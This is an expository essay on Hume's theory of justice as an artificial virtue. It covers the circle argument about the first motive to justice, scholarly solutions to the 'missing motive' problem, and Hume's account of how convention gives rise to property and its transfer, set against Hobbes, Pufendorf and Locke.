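# Hume's artificial virtues and the conventional origin of justice, property and promising

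## The accounts of justice Hume inherited

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher and historian who held that respect for property and the keeping of promises are virtues people invented. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he imagines someone who has borrowed money on condition that he return it in a few days. When the time is up and the lender asks for the money, what reason or motive does the borrower have to repay it? Anyone who grew up in a civilised society will answer that honesty requires it, and Hume thinks this is a perfectly good answer for such a person. But someone without that upbringing would find it unintelligible and would want to know what "honesty" consists in.

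Hume argues that without society's rules, nothing in human nature would move people to repay every lender in every case. In his account, people came to leave one another's goods alone and keep their word because each saw that he gained by doing so as long as others did the same. A convention grew out of this common interest, and sympathy, upbringing and the wish for a good name then turned the interest into a duty.

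Hume worked this out in three places. The full account is in the third book of the *Treatise*, on morals, published in 1740. Scholars cite the *Treatise* by book, part, section and paragraph, so the loan is at T 3.2.1.9. The essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) discusses the idea that people owe their government obedience because they, or their ancestors, consented to it. *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), cited as EPM, covers much of the same ground as the *Treatise* in a more readable form, but there are real differences. Rachel Cohon points out in *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Hume does not explicitly distinguish natural from artificial virtues in the *Enquiry*, while in the *Treatise* nearly everything about justice depends on that distinction.

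### What earlier writers would have told the borrower

Thomas Hobbes would have said that the borrower had made a covenant, a binding agreement to do something later, and that the state would punish him for breaking it. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined injustice as the failure to perform a covenant. Where nobody has made a covenant, he argued, nobody has given up any right, and everyone has a right to everything. But a covenant that rests on trust is void while either side has reason to fear that the other will not perform, and without a government people always have reason to fear this. Hobbes therefore held that there is no injustice or property until there is a power that can frighten everyone into performing their covenants.

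Hobbes also considered the Foole, a character who asks why a man should keep a covenant when he would do better by breaking it. Hobbes replied that nobody survives a war of all against all without allies. A man who breaks faith shows that he is willing to deceive those who help him, so they will accept him, or keep him, only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's mistakes. This seems a decent reply to a cheat who is likely to get caught. It is much weaker against one who cheats only when he is unlikely to be caught, and Hume returned to that kind of cheat in 1751.

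Hume agreed with Hobbes that justice is a human invention and that it arises from self-interest. But he thought people were less selfish than Hobbes claimed, and that they could have property without first having a sovereign. He also denied that justice and property could have begun with a covenant, because he considered promising itself a human invention.

Samuel Pufendorf (1632–1694), a German jurist, traced property to agreement. His short textbook of 1673, *On the Duty of Man and Citizen*, was used in university teaching for a century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Freiherr von Pufendorf*. There, in *On Duty as regards the Acquisition of Ownership*, he supposed that God at first left the things of the earth open to everyone, on the understanding that people would make whatever arrangements peace and good order required. While people were few, they let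 each man keep what he had gathered for his own use but left its source in common, so he owned the apple he picked and nobody owned the tree. Later, their numbers grew and they began to cultivate. To avoid quarrels, they divided up the sources too, and agreed that anything left over should go to whoever claimed it first. Property therefore arose from God's will, human consent, and an agreement that was "at least tacit". Nobody had to divide sunlight, air or running water, since one person's use leaves as much for the next.

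Much of this reappears in Hume, including the air and the water, and so does the word "convention". The translator of a modern version, *On duty in acquiring ownership of things*, indicates that Pufendorf's Latin is *conventio* where he describes the added rule about leftovers. Pufendorf also held that ownership is one of the "moral entities", which intelligent beings impose on physical things that do not have them by nature. A field looks the same whether or not it has an owner. Hume could accept all of that, but not that ownership rests on a pact, because a pact binds only people who already have a duty to keep pacts. Pufendorf had a law of nature to supply that duty, but Hume had to find a kind of convention that works without one.

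John Locke thought, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that property could begin without anybody's agreement. Like Pufendorf, he started with a world that God gave to mankind in common, and he tried to show how people could come to own parts of it "without any express compact". A man comes to own a thing through the labour of taking it out of the common state, so in Locke's example the deer belongs to the Indian who killed it. He may take only as much as he can use before it spoils. On this account, the lender's claim to his money goes back, through however many exchanges, to rights that people had before any society made rules about them. The borrower must respect those rights whether or not his neighbours have settled on a practice of doing so.

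Tideman (2021), in *Pufendorf's Theory of the Origin of Property Rights*, reads Locke's chapter as a commentary on Pufendorf that mistakes an explanation of how ownership comes about for an account of what makes it rightful. Tideman calls Pufendorf's theory "not at all normative", which is probably too strong, because Pufendorf was writing about duties and his first settlers decide what others *ought not* to take. Tideman also makes the good point that Locke's argument holds only where there are plenty of natural opportunities to go round and people are not living in community. This restriction is awkward because people mostly quarrel over property when they live close together and there is not enough.

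Hobbes, Pufendorf and Locke mainly asked where rights and duties come from. Two writers closer to Hume's time asked what happens in people when they approve of an action or feel bound to do it.

Francis Hutcheson, the Scottish-Irish philosopher who taught at Glasgow, held that people have a moral sense, through which they respond to the characters of others with feelings of approval or disapproval. He also held that every moral principle reduces to benevolence. On this view, an honest borrower is one who wishes the lender, or mankind, well. Hume adopted the moral sense almost entirely but resisted the reduction to benevolence. Cohon explains that he did so partly because he doubted that benevolence was strong enough to counter people's ordinary desire to acquire things. Most people are generous, but much more so toward their children than toward their creditors.

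Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician and satirist in London, argued that scheming politicians had used flattery to instil the ideas of virtue and vice in people, so as to manage them more easily. On this account, our borrower repays his loan because someone has taught him to be proud of repaying it. Burroughs (2015) argues that Hutcheson never dealt adequately with this theory, because he said too little about how far education and custom shape what people think good, and that Hume did better by conceding part of it. Hume accepted that politicians could strengthen moral feeling, but denied that they could have created it in people who had none.

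In his lecture notes *History of Modern Ethics*, Darwall puts Hume midway between Hobbes and Hutcheson. Hume agrees with Hutcheson that there can be virtue before there are any laws or customs, since a kind person is admirable anywhere, and with Hobbes that some virtues, including justice, need human artifice. This seems right about Hume's moral theory as a whole, though on property alone he is surely closest to Pufendorf.

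### Natural and artificial virtues

For Hume, a virtue is a motive or settled character trait that people approve of. When they praise an action, they treat it as a sign of the person's motive or character. If they blame a man for failing to act, then learn that he had the right motive but an unknown obstacle stopped him, they withdraw their blame and think as well of him as if he had acted.

In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume describes moral approval as a particular kind of pleasure, which a person feels when he considers a character in general, apart from his own interest. The kind of pleasure matters because good wine and good music also please people, in different ways, but nobody calls a wine virtuous. Setting aside self-interest matters because an enemy's good qualities harm us, yet we can esteem him for them if we have the temper to separate what is bad for us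 from what is morally bad.

A *natural* virtue is one whose motive people have, and approve of, without any convention. The standard example is a parent's care for a child, and Hume put generosity, gratitude and friendship in the same class. With an *artificial* virtue, both the motive and the approval depend on a convention. If no rules settled who was to have what, nobody could respect property or be admired for respecting it. Besides honesty about property, the artificial virtues in Hume's *Treatise* include keeping promises, allegiance to government, princes' observance of the laws of nations, chastity and good manners.

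Readers have often taken "artificial" to mean "fake", as Hume anticipated. He complained that no word is more ambiguous than "nature", and he distinguished three senses of "natural". The first is whatever is not a miracle, which makes vice and virtue both natural, along with everything else. The second is what is common rather than rare. Hume thought moral feeling was natural in this sense if anything is, because no nation, and no person in any nation, has ever been entirely without it. The third is what comes about without human design. He denies that justice is natural only in this last sense, though he cautions that people's plans and projects operate as necessarily as heat and cold do.

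Hume goes further at T 3.2.1.19, where he calls mankind "an inventive species" and says that an obvious and absolutely necessary invention may as well be called natural. The rules of justice are artificial but "not arbitrary", much as shelter is made by people yet found everywhere. Hume is even willing to call these rules Laws of Nature, the old name that Hobbes and Pufendorf used, provided that "natural" means common to the species or inseparable from it. Darwall notes that this view sets Hume apart from Hobbes, for whom justice could require anything that a powerful sovereign chose to command. Hume thinks people cannot do without some settled rule about possession, but many different rules might do, so societies need not all distribute goods in the same way.

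### Justice, property and sympathy

Hume's "justice" covers much less than the word does now. He means respect for the rules of property, for transfer by consent, and for promises. Cohon rightly calls the usage "strangely narrow". It does not cover fair wages, fair punishment, or whether anyone deserves what he owns. Hume does say that a rich man has a moral obligation to share what he can spare with people in need, but he treats this as a matter of benevolence. A miser who gives nothing away but pays all his debts is therefore just in Hume's sense.

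*Possession* is having a thing in one's control, and *property* is possession that the rules of justice make secure. A thief possesses the coat he stole, but it is still its owner's property. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume argues that the relation between an owner and his goods is a moral one that exists only because there are rules of justice. A traditional definition, which Hobbes quotes from the medieval universities, made justice the constant will to give every man his own. Hume thinks that explaining the origin of justice this way is circular, because nothing is anyone's own until there are rules of justice. If he is right, Locke's hunter does not own the deer he has killed until such rules exist.

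This also separates him from Hobbes, who gave everyone in the state of nature a right to everything. Hume gives them no rights of this kind, and at T 3.2.2.28 he specifies that he is not declaring it permissible to violate other people's property in that imaginary condition, since no property existed there.

The remaining term is *sympathy*, which in ordinary English means something like pity or goodwill. In Hume it is the process by which one person comes to feel what another feels, which he explains in *Of the love of fame*. When I see a man's face or hear his voice, I form an idea of his anger. For Hume, an idea of a feeling differs from the feeling itself only in being fainter. I am also always vividly aware of myself, and anything I connect with myself takes on some of that vividness. I connect the angry man with myself because he is a human being like me, and perhaps a neighbour or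 a cousin. My idea of his anger therefore grows more vivid until it becomes actual anger. This happens more easily when the connection is closer, which is why people catch the moods of their own family more readily than those of strangers.

Hatred and resentment pass from person to person just as courage and good cheer do, and no one has to be kind for this to happen. So a bystander with no money in the loan and no particular liking for the lender can feel some of the lender's annoyance when the borrower refuses to pay.

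## Why duty cannot be the first motive to justice (1740)

Hume accepts honesty as a civilised borrower's reason for repaying his loan, but argues that it cannot have been the first reason anyone had. Commentators call this the circle argument. It comes just before the example of the loan in the *Treatise*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People praise an action only as a sign of the motive behind it, so an action is virtuous only if it comes from a virtuous motive.
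2. Nobody can act out of regard for an action's virtue unless the action is already virtuous.
3. Some virtuous motive must therefore have made the action virtuous before anyone could have this regard for it.
4. That earlier motive cannot be the regard for the action's virtue, because the regard depends on it.
5. So for every kind of virtuous action, human nature must contain some other motive for doing it.

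Hume calls the last step an "undoubted maxim" (T 3.2.1.7).

People blame a father who neglects his child because his neglect shows a lack of natural affection, which Hume thinks every parent ought to have. If parents had no duty to feel this affection, he argues, they could have no duty to look after their children, and no father could look after his child because it was his duty. The duty of care therefore depends on a prior affection. Likewise, a generous man relieves the poor and helps strangers out of humanity, and his humanity makes his actions good. Any thought he has about how good they are is "a secondary consideration".

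Hume doesn't explain what is wrong with the circle, but Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume on the Artificial Virtues*, finds two problems with it. First, a person whose only motive was to do the virtuous thing would have no idea what to do, like one of a couple who each want only to satisfy the other's desires. Until one of them wants something else, such as dinner, neither has a reason to do anything in particular. Second, nobody could explain why the action was virtuous, since its virtue would come from a motive that is good only if the action is already virtuous.

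Rejecting the second premise, which looks like the weak one, does little to avoid Hume's conclusion. People often do things out of duty that turn out to be wrong, so they can evidently have a regard for virtue that isn't there. But in *Hume's Justice and the Problem of the Missing Motive*, Cruise (2024) replaces the regard with a mere belief that the action is virtuous, and the same problem arises. For Hume, to believe that repaying a loan is virtuous is to believe that it would be virtuous if someone did it from a certain motive. If that motive is the belief that repaying is virtuous, we have to ask again which motive that belief refers to, and so on forever. Cruise therefore thinks the problem is a regress more than a circle, which seems right but doesn't change the conclusion.

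Hume's argument applies only to someone who wants to do right and has no other idea of what makes an action right. A follower of Immanuel Kant, who might call duty the best motive there is, does have such an idea. Kant tests what duty requires by asking whether everyone could act on the same principle, and whether the action treats people as ends and not merely as means. Sayre-McCord points out that wanting to pass this test is already more than a bare regard for virtue, so Kant escapes the circle.

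### Acting from duty without the usual motive

Hume considers the objection that people sometimes act from duty alone (T 3.2.1.8). He agrees that they do, but his argument allows for this. Suppose a man feels no gratitude to someone who has helped him. Because gratitude is common in human nature, he may hate himself for lacking it. So he returns the favour from a sense of duty, hoping to acquire gratitude by practice, or at least to hide from himself that he has none. He is even pleased to do it, and thinks he has done his duty. Hume explains that actions matter at first only as signs of motives, but people get used to attending to the signs and partly forget the motives.

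The maxim still holds in this case because the ungrateful man is copying people who are grateful. If nobody had ever felt gratitude, there would be no grateful actions for him to copy, and he would have nothing to hate himself for. Hume requires only that the motive exist somewhere in human nature, not in everyone who does the action. This is easy to accept for gratitude or parental love, but it is much harder to say whom an honest borrower would be copying.

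### The motives Hume rejects

Hume rejects the obvious candidate for the first motive to justice, which is self-interest, including concern for one's reputation. He argues that if people ought to be honest only because honesty benefits them, they have no reason to be honest once the benefit stops. He also considers self-love, "when it acts at its liberty", the source of all injustice and violence, so it can hardly be what makes people just.

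Hume has three replies to anyone who suggests the public interest as the motive instead. First, the public benefits from the rules of justice only after people have set up a convention, so the public interest is not naturally attached to those rules. Second, the loan might have been secret, and the lender might want it repaid in secret too, to hide his wealth. Repayment would then set no example to anybody, and Hume concludes that the public would no longer have an interest in it, yet no moralist would say that the debt had lapsed. Third, people who pay their creditors are not thinking about the public. That motive is "too remote and too sublime" to have much effect on most people when their own money is at stake.

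Hume's argument from the secret loan is a little quick, because the public might still be better off if the money went back to a careful lender than if it stayed with a careless borrower. But repayment might equally leave the public worse off, and Hume needs only the fact that the borrower would owe the money either way.

Hume also denies that people love mankind as such. They feel for anyone whose suffering comes vividly before them, but he attributes this to sympathy, which also extends to animals. If there were a universal love of mankind, he argues, a good quality in someone would produce more affection than an equally bad quality would produce hatred, and experience shows otherwise. An Englishman who meets another in Italy treats him as a friend, but because the two are connected by nationality, and that connection feels stronger when few people share it.

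Hume also argues that kindness to the particular lender cannot be the first motive for repaying a loan, because the borrower owes the money even when kindness would not lead him to repay it. The lender could be an enemy, or a vicious man whom everyone has reason to hate. He could be a miser who will never use the money, or a "profligate debauchee" whom it will only harm. The borrower might also have a family who badly need it.

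In a less famous argument, Hume grants that benevolence can explain why a rich man ought to help people in need. But if benevolence were also the reason for leaving other people's goods alone, nobody would be obliged to leave a neighbour with more than he was obliged to give him. I have no duty to give my rich neighbour a second house, so if he had one, I would be more or less free to take it. One objection is that taking a thing is crueller than not giving it, because people grow attached to what they have. Hume replies that they are attached to it chiefly because they regard it as their property, and the idea of property is what he is trying to explain.

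Sayre-McCord adds that even when one of these motives gets the loan repaid, it isn't what people admire in an honest borrower, a point Hume doesn't emphasise. Someone who repays to protect his credit is prudent, and someone who repays because the lender is poor is kind. *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind* (Cohon 2006) makes the same point about keeping one's word. A trustworthy person honours her contracts with banks and credit card companies, though she has no reason to be concerned about their welfare.

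Hume argues at T 3.2.1.17 that people have "naturally no real or universal motive" for observing the rules of justice except that it is right to observe them. He has already argued that this cannot be the first motive. He therefore concludes that, unless nature has built a fallacy into us, the sense of justice arises "artificially, tho' necessarily from education, and human conventions".

The word "naturally" means that Hume rules out only the motives people would have if there were no conventions. Without it, he would be saying that people have no motive to be just except duty, which contradicts his maxim. Sayre-McCord notes that the word was missing from the first edition and that Hume wrote it into his own copy.

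### The missing motive

Hume accepts that honest people repay their debts because it is honest to do so, but argues that there must also be some other motive. He argues that this motive is not natural self-interest, public spirit or kindness, but never clearly says what it is. Cruise calls this "the problem of the missing motive", and philosophers have proposed several solutions.

Annette Baier thought the motive was self-interest, once a convention has redirected it toward the long-term gains from secure possession, and David Gauthier defended a version of this view. In its favour, Hume calls self-interest "the original motive to the establishment of justice" (T 3.2.2.24), and the self-love he rejected was self-love acting "at its liberty". But he also grants that a man may "impoverish himself by a single instance of integrity" (T 3.2.2.22), so even a man who took the longest view of his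 own interest would sometimes keep money he owed.

A further question is why anyone would admire such a motive. Baier answered that spectators approve of it because it leads to public good. Botros (2015), in *Hume, Justice and Sympathy*, objects that this reverses Hume's view. Hume held that actions get their merit from motives, but on Baier's account the motive gets its merit from the results of the actions.

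Chamberlain, in *Justice and the Tendency towards Good*, argues that self-interest was the motive to justice only in the early stages. People first followed the rules because they gained by doing so. They saw that this tended to make others happy, and got used to approving of it. Now they approve of just actions in general, and will repay even the debauchee from a sense of duty. This treats modern borrowers rather like the ungrateful man of T 3.2.1.8, and it explains why duty is enough for them. But it also requires people to have approved of the original self-interested motive, which is hard to believe. They may well have been glad that their neighbours were prudent without thinking them just.

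Gauthier came to doubt that self-interest could motivate justice, because of the sensible knave, who breaks the rules only when it is safe. In "Artificial Virtues and the Sensible Knave" (1992), he argued that Hume's theory makes ordinary morality rest on a mistake, because people take justice to be a duty when the motive that would make it one is not really available. Baier replied that someone who isn't a knave has a different psychology, and that his true interest lies in continuing to abhor secret dishonesty.

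Baron (1982), in *Hume's Noble Lie*, argued that on Hume's view a misconception of the true value of justice moves people to be just. The best evidence for this reading is a remark in the *Enquiry* that a man "has but a bad grace, who delivers a theory, however true", if it leads to dangerous practice (EPM 9.14). This would explain why Hume kept quiet about the motive. But he also writes that the moral feeling about the rules of justice "follows naturally, and of itself", and that politicians and parents only strengthen it (T 3.2.6.11). Sayre-McCord also objects that it would be odd for Hume to count traits as virtues because they are useful or agreeable but exclude one as useful as justice.

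Knud Haakonssen proposed a milder fiction. As Botros explains it, people see that just behaviour does good and imagine that others must have some admirable motive for it. They hate themselves for lacking this motive, and so begin to act from duty. Haakonssen relies on T 3.2.1.8, but Botros points out that Hume's example makes sense only where most people feel gratitude. In Haakonssen's story, nobody has the admirable motive and everyone is trying to make up for lacking it.

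Cohon's solution in *Hume's Morality* (2008) is that the maxim holds for the natural virtues but not for justice, where people's approval of honest actions itself supplies the motive. She had earlier argued that this is hard to see because people wrongly expect every virtue, including the artificial ones, to work like benevolence, with a non-moral motive first and approval afterwards. The exception is plausible because, once there are rules about loans, a borrower can find out what honesty requires from the sum and the date, without asking about anyone's motives, so his wish to do the honest thing has definite content. James Harris went further and held that Hume gives up the search for a virtuous motive to justice altogether, because people approve of just actions for their consequences.

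Cohon's best textual evidence is Hume's remark in "Of the Original Contract" that duties such as justice "are performed entirely from a sense of obligation". Don Garrett replied that "obligation" here need not mean moral duty, because in the *Treatise* Hume calls people's interest in being just a "natural obligation". Chamberlain answers that Hume never mentions natural obligation in the essay, and that he is contrasting these duties with things people do by instinct, without any idea of obligation. Chamberlain's reading seems more convincing. But the *Treatise* itself is a problem for Cohon, because Botros finds Hume stating the maxim without reservation seven times while discussing the artificial virtues, and Hume never withdraws it.

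The remaining possibility is that the convention creates a new motive that is neither a natural passion nor a sense of duty. Hume writes, when discussing promises, that human conventions "create a new motive" (T 3.2.5.10), and this reading fits well with the word "naturally" that he added to his own copy.

Garrett thought the new motive was a settled policy of following the rules. The people who first made the rules had little experience of society and were desperate for some security, so they would hardly have thought to follow them in general but cheat now and then. Hume writes that anyone who cares about his character must "fix an inviolable law to himself" (T 3.2.2.27). Darwall agreed that Hume needed this motive but doubted that Hume's view of motivation allowed it. Hume held that, instincts aside, people act only to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and following a rule for its own sake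 seems to do neither. According to Chamberlain, Garrett answers that a belief about the benefits of a general policy can also move people to act.

Sayre-McCord has a different worry, that Hume does not treat the rules as inviolable. A good man who falls among ruffians may pick up any sword he can find, whoever owns it (EPM 3.9). Sayre-McCord suggests that the just person is willing to do her share, as the rules define it, in an arrangement that benefits everyone, provided that others do theirs. She can want to do this without thinking about virtue, so there is no circle. This fits Hume's description of a convention, in which each person acts on the understanding that the others will do their part (T 3.2.2.10).

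Cruise finds this attractive but objects that Hume never says that just people act to reciprocate. He proposes instead a concern for the well-being of everyone the convention affects, which leads people to keep the rules as long as others do. He cites the *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), where Hume says that a man adheres to justice from "a calm regard to public good", or to his character. The obvious objection is Hume's statement that people paying their debts "look not so far as the public interest". Cruise replies that a motive can work without being in one's thoughts. A father who sets off to collect his daughter may be thinking only that school is out, though he goes because he wants her to be safe. If she had stayed at home ill, the same thought wouldn't move him. Similarly, Cruise argues, the thought that a debt is owed would stop moving a just person who found that the rules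 did the public no good.

This is ingenious, but Hume said that the public interest is both absent from people's thoughts and too weak to move most of them against their private interest. It isn't clear that a convention would make it much stronger. Sayre-McCord's motive is easier to find in ordinary people, who will often do their part if others do but resent being the only ones. It is probably the best account of an honest borrower's motive, though Hume never quite stated it.

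## How a convention creates property (1740)

People can do their share in an arrangement only if one exists, so Hume explains how people with no idea of justice could have developed one. He starts with their natural disadvantages. A lion needs a lot of meat but has the strength and speed to get it, and a sheep is weak but needs only grass. Human beings need clothes, shelter and food that they have to hunt or grow, but their bodies are poorly suited to getting them. They make up for this by living together. Several people can do work too heavy for one, each gets better at a trade by sticking to it, and anyone who has bad luck can turn to the others for help.

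Hume thought that people living alone in the wild could never have worked out the benefits of society by reflection. They learned them through family life, because sexual attraction brought couples together and their children kept them together. Parents govern the household because they are stronger and wiser, and their affection stops them from governing too harshly. The children get used to company, notice what they gain from it, and lose some of the "rough corners" that would make them hard to live with.

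But family affection can also set people against their neighbours. Hume thinks philosophers have greatly exaggerated human selfishness. In his view, a man rarely loves any single person more than himself, but his kind feelings, taken together, nearly always outweigh his selfish ones. Most men who control a family's money, for example, spend the largest part of it on their wives and children. But a man who will take his neighbour's corn to feed his children is no easier to live beside than one who will eat it himself, so Hume considers this generosity almost as great an obstacle to a large society as selfishness.

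Hume thought moral feeling would not have helped at this stage, because people without conventions judge one another by the usual strength of human affections. These are strongest toward oneself, weaker toward family and friends, and weakest toward strangers. People would therefore blame a man who put a stranger before his own family, and their moral ideas would make them more partial.

This partiality is dangerous only because of the kind of things people want. Hume divides goods into three kinds: satisfaction of mind, the advantages of the body, and possessions. Nobody can take the first from us. Someone can deprive us of the second but gains nothing by it, since blinding another person doesn't improve one's own sight. Possessions can pass to someone else without losing their usefulness, and there are never enough of them to satisfy everyone.

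Hume calls the desire to acquire possessions for ourselves and our friends "insatiable, perpetual, universal, and directly destructive of society" (T 3.2.2.12). Kindness to strangers is too weak to control it. The only passion strong enough to do so is the desire itself, once people notice that they will acquire much more in a peaceful society than by grabbing what they can and living alone. Hume's explanation therefore requires only that people be sensible enough to see where their interest lies, whether self-interest is a virtue or a vice.

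### Agreement without a promise

At T 3.2.2.10, Hume defines a convention as "a general sense of common interest", which people express to one another and which leads them to follow certain rules. I see that it is in my interest to leave you in possession of your goods, provided you do the same for me. You see that you have the same interest. When we have each expressed this interest and both know that we share it, we act accordingly.

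A common interest is not enough unless each person knows that the others share it. Two neighbours might both prefer peace to stealing from each other, yet go on stealing because neither knows what the other prefers. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had made a related point about property, which Hume quotes in *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*. Grotius argued that property could not have begun with a private decision, because other people would not have known what to leave alone, and several of them might have wanted the same thing.

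People need not express their interest in words. Hume supposes that whoever first has the opportunity performs an act of justice, which "becomes an example to others" (T 3.2.2.22). Each person leaves others' possessions alone because he expects them to do the same, and would otherwise have no motive to. The rule takes hold slowly, as people break it, suffer for it and return to it. Repeated experience convinces them that others share their interest and will probably follow the rule in future.

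Hume illustrates convention with two men rowing a boat. Each pulls his oar because the other does, although "they have never given promises to each other". The example shows clearly how people can act together without promises. It fits property less well, because a rower who stops pulling gets nowhere and his companion notices at once, whereas a thief gains what he steals and may never be caught.

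Hume's other examples, language and money, are closer to property in some ways. Speakers settled on the meanings of words gradually, without an explicit agreement, and a newcomer has good reason to use a word as everyone else does. Likewise, people accept gold and silver as payment for things worth far more to them than the metal, because they expect others to accept it in turn. Both conventions extend to large numbers of strangers, as property does.

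Hume considers promising a human invention too, so the convention cannot itself be a promise. In the appendix, he grants that "convention" most often means a promise, but he finds it absurd to derive justice from a convention in that sense. Keeping promises is part of justice, and our obligation to keep them cannot come from a further promise to do so (EPM App. 3.7).

Panichas (1983), in *Hume's Theory of Property*, argues that Hume's convention is Hobbes's original contract, since in both cases people restrain themselves on condition that others do, for the sake of peace. The purpose is the same, but Hobbes's parties transfer rights to one another, and Hume's have no rights to transfer. If one of Hume's parties goes back to stealing, he hasn't broken his word, but the others lose their reason to leave his things alone. Grotius, whose theory Hume calls "in the main" the same as his own, described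 the origin of property as a kind of pact, express or tacit. This is a little awkward for Hume, though he presumably took a tacit pact to be no more than a convention.

Once people have such a convention, they acquire the ideas of justice and injustice, and only then can they understand property, right and obligation. Hume therefore says that writers commit "a very gross fallacy" when they use property, right or obligation to explain the origin of justice (T 3.2.2.11). Natural moral feeling couldn't supply a fixed right to anything, because everyone's feelings favour himself and his own friends, so two families would feel differently about who should have the same field. Sayre-McCord says that until some rule distinguishes what is mine from what is yours, nobody has to do anything in particular about property.

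Hume's parties agree to leave one another in possession of "his goods", which can mean the things each person has the power to use, move, alter or destroy as he pleases. This reading follows Hume's definition of possession in *Of the rules, which determine property*, and it gives him a reply to anyone who suspects him of the same fallacy. If "his goods" meant the goods each person owns, the convention would presuppose what it was supposed to explain. But people can identify possession without knowing about ownership, as when they see who is wearing a coat without knowing whose it is.

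The reply works less well for things that are not so close at hand. Hume says that we possess a wild boar in our trap if it cannot escape, but asks how we can tell an impossible escape from a very improbable one. He also notes that a hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion thinks it unjust if someone else rushes in and seizes it. A man reaching for an apple has no such complaint if someone quicker takes it, although he was just as close to having it. People's judgments about possession therefore already depend partly on something like a rule. This doesn't make the account circular, because people can begin with clear cases, such as the coats they are wearing, and settle the harder ones later.

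### The state of nature and the golden age

Hume denies that people lived as savages before they formed societies, as the story so far might suggest. The rule about possessions is simple, and every parent has to establish it to keep peace among the children, so people could never have lived for long without it. He therefore calls the state of nature "a mere fiction" (T 3.2.2.15). He doesn't object to philosophers' reasoning about it, because physicists also treat a single motion as if it were made up of two, while knowing that it is not. The state of nature shows what human passions would do without any understanding to direct them, though people have always had both.

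This makes the solitary savages easier to accept, but it doesn't fully explain how people get from the family to the convention. A child leaves his brother's toy alone because his father is stronger and can make him, but two strangers of roughly equal strength need another reason to leave each other's possessions alone. Family life can teach people that restraint is worthwhile, but they still need to discover that someone outside the family has learned the same lesson. Hume allows that people separated by accident from their different societies might have to form a new one, and they would be in very nearly the position he describes.

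The poets' fiction was a golden age when rivers flowed with wine and milk and nobody was greedy or cruel. Hume finds it more instructive than the philosophers' fiction because the poets saw that in such an age nobody would distinguish mine from thine. He concludes that justice arises only because people are selfish and have limited generosity, while the things they want are scarce and easily change hands. The American philosopher John Rawls later called these conditions the "circumstances of justice", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains.

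In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume changes the conditions one at a time to show that they matter. He first imagines that nature supplies everything in abundance. Nobody would then bother to call a thing his own, because he could replace it by stretching out his hand. This is why people leave air in common, and why people in dry countries with plenty of land have sometimes owned wells but not fields, for which Hume cites Genesis. He then imagines that goods are as scarce as they are now but everyone cares as much about others as about himself. Nobody would put up landmarks between his neighbour's field and his own. Close families come near to this, and new religious movements have often tried to hold their goods in common, until their members' selfishness returned.

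Extreme scarcity has the same effect as abundance. After a shipwreck, survivors seize whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owned it, and Hume doubts that anyone would call this a crime. He also doesn't expect people starving in a besieged city to die out of respect for property. Even in less desperate times, governments open private granaries without the owners' consent.

Hume draws two conclusions from these cases in the *Treatise*. First, a strong concern for the public cannot have been the original motive for the rules, because people who had it would never have thought of them. Second, people do not discover justice by reason in the way they discover eternal truths, such as that two and two make four, which hold however rich people are. The duty to respect property would disappear if everyone were rich enough.

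Kind people would probably have more use for property than Hume suggests. Panichas points out that even very altruistic people who want only a limited number of things can come into conflict if they intend to use the same ones. One generous man may want a barn for a school while another wants it for a hospital, and a rule of ownership would save them a long argument. But as Panichas recognises, this also strengthens Hume's explanation, because the need for such rules no longer depends on a gloomy view of human nature.

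### Who owns what

A general agreement to leave possessions alone does not settle who should have which things. Hume rejects giving each thing to whoever can make the best use of it, because several people may be equally suited to the same thing, and they are all too partial to judge. In the *Enquiry*, he rejects a rule that rewards virtue for much the same reason, since everyone thinks highly of his own merits. He takes equality more seriously, and admits that a departure from it takes more satisfaction from the poor than it gives the rich. But he argues that people's different skills and habits would soon upset equal shares, and that to restore them a government would have to watch everybody and become a tyranny.

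At the founding of a society, Hume thinks, people would let everyone keep what he already had. They grow fond of things they have long used, and easily do without things they have never owned. This rule of *present possession* would be disastrous later, because every successful thief would own what he had stolen. In an established society, Hume therefore finds four other sources of property:

- **Occupation**, or first possession, gives an unowned thing to whoever takes it first. People want someone to own it as soon as possible, so that nobody fights over it, and the first possessor attracts the most attention.
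- **Prescription**, or long possession, gives a thing to someone who has held it for a long time, when nobody can discover who had it first.
- **Accession** gives an owner the lesser things closely connected with what he already owns, such as the fruit of his garden and the calves of his cows.
- **Succession** gives a dead person's goods to the children or near relations. Hume presumes that this is what the dead person wanted, and thinks people work harder when they can provide for those they love.

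Hume uses prescription to argue about what property is. A clear title to a field may seem doubtful after fifty years, even if someone can prove all the facts on which it rests. Time has changed how people feel about the field without changing the field itself. Hume concludes that property is "not any thing real in the objects, but is the offspring of the sentiments" (T 3.2.3.9).

All these rules depend heavily on luck, so they often leave people with things they don't need. Society would collapse if everyone could seize whatever suited him better, but a ban on parting with anything would leave the farmer stuck with his surplus corn. In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume therefore argues that possession should be stable except when an owner agrees to give a thing to someone else. This exception causes no quarrels and lets people specialise and trade.

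Lawyers usually require the owner to hand the thing over as well. Hume's explanation is that people find it hard to imagine an invisible relation passing from one person to another, so they look for something they can see. When they can't hand over the thing itself, they use a symbol, such as the keys of a granary for the corn inside. Hume compares this to Roman Catholic ritual, which he considered superstition. In the *Enquiry*, he admits that all property would look equally superstitious to anyone who ignored its usefulness. His example is a coat that it was a crime to wear an hour ago but is innocent to wear now, because someone has said a few words.

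### Where interest leaves the question open

In a long footnote, Hume suspects that the imagination, more than public interest, fixes most of the rules. The mind likes to add a new relation to one it already sees, which is also why people arrange the books in a library by size or kind. A man is already visibly connected with the things he holds, so it feels natural to add a further connection by making him their owner. The *Enquiry* puts more weight on usefulness, but even there Hume calls it "pretty indifferent" which possessions go to which people. The two views fit together fairly well, because public interest requires some settled rule and excludes the worst candidates, while the imagination determines which of the others people adopt.

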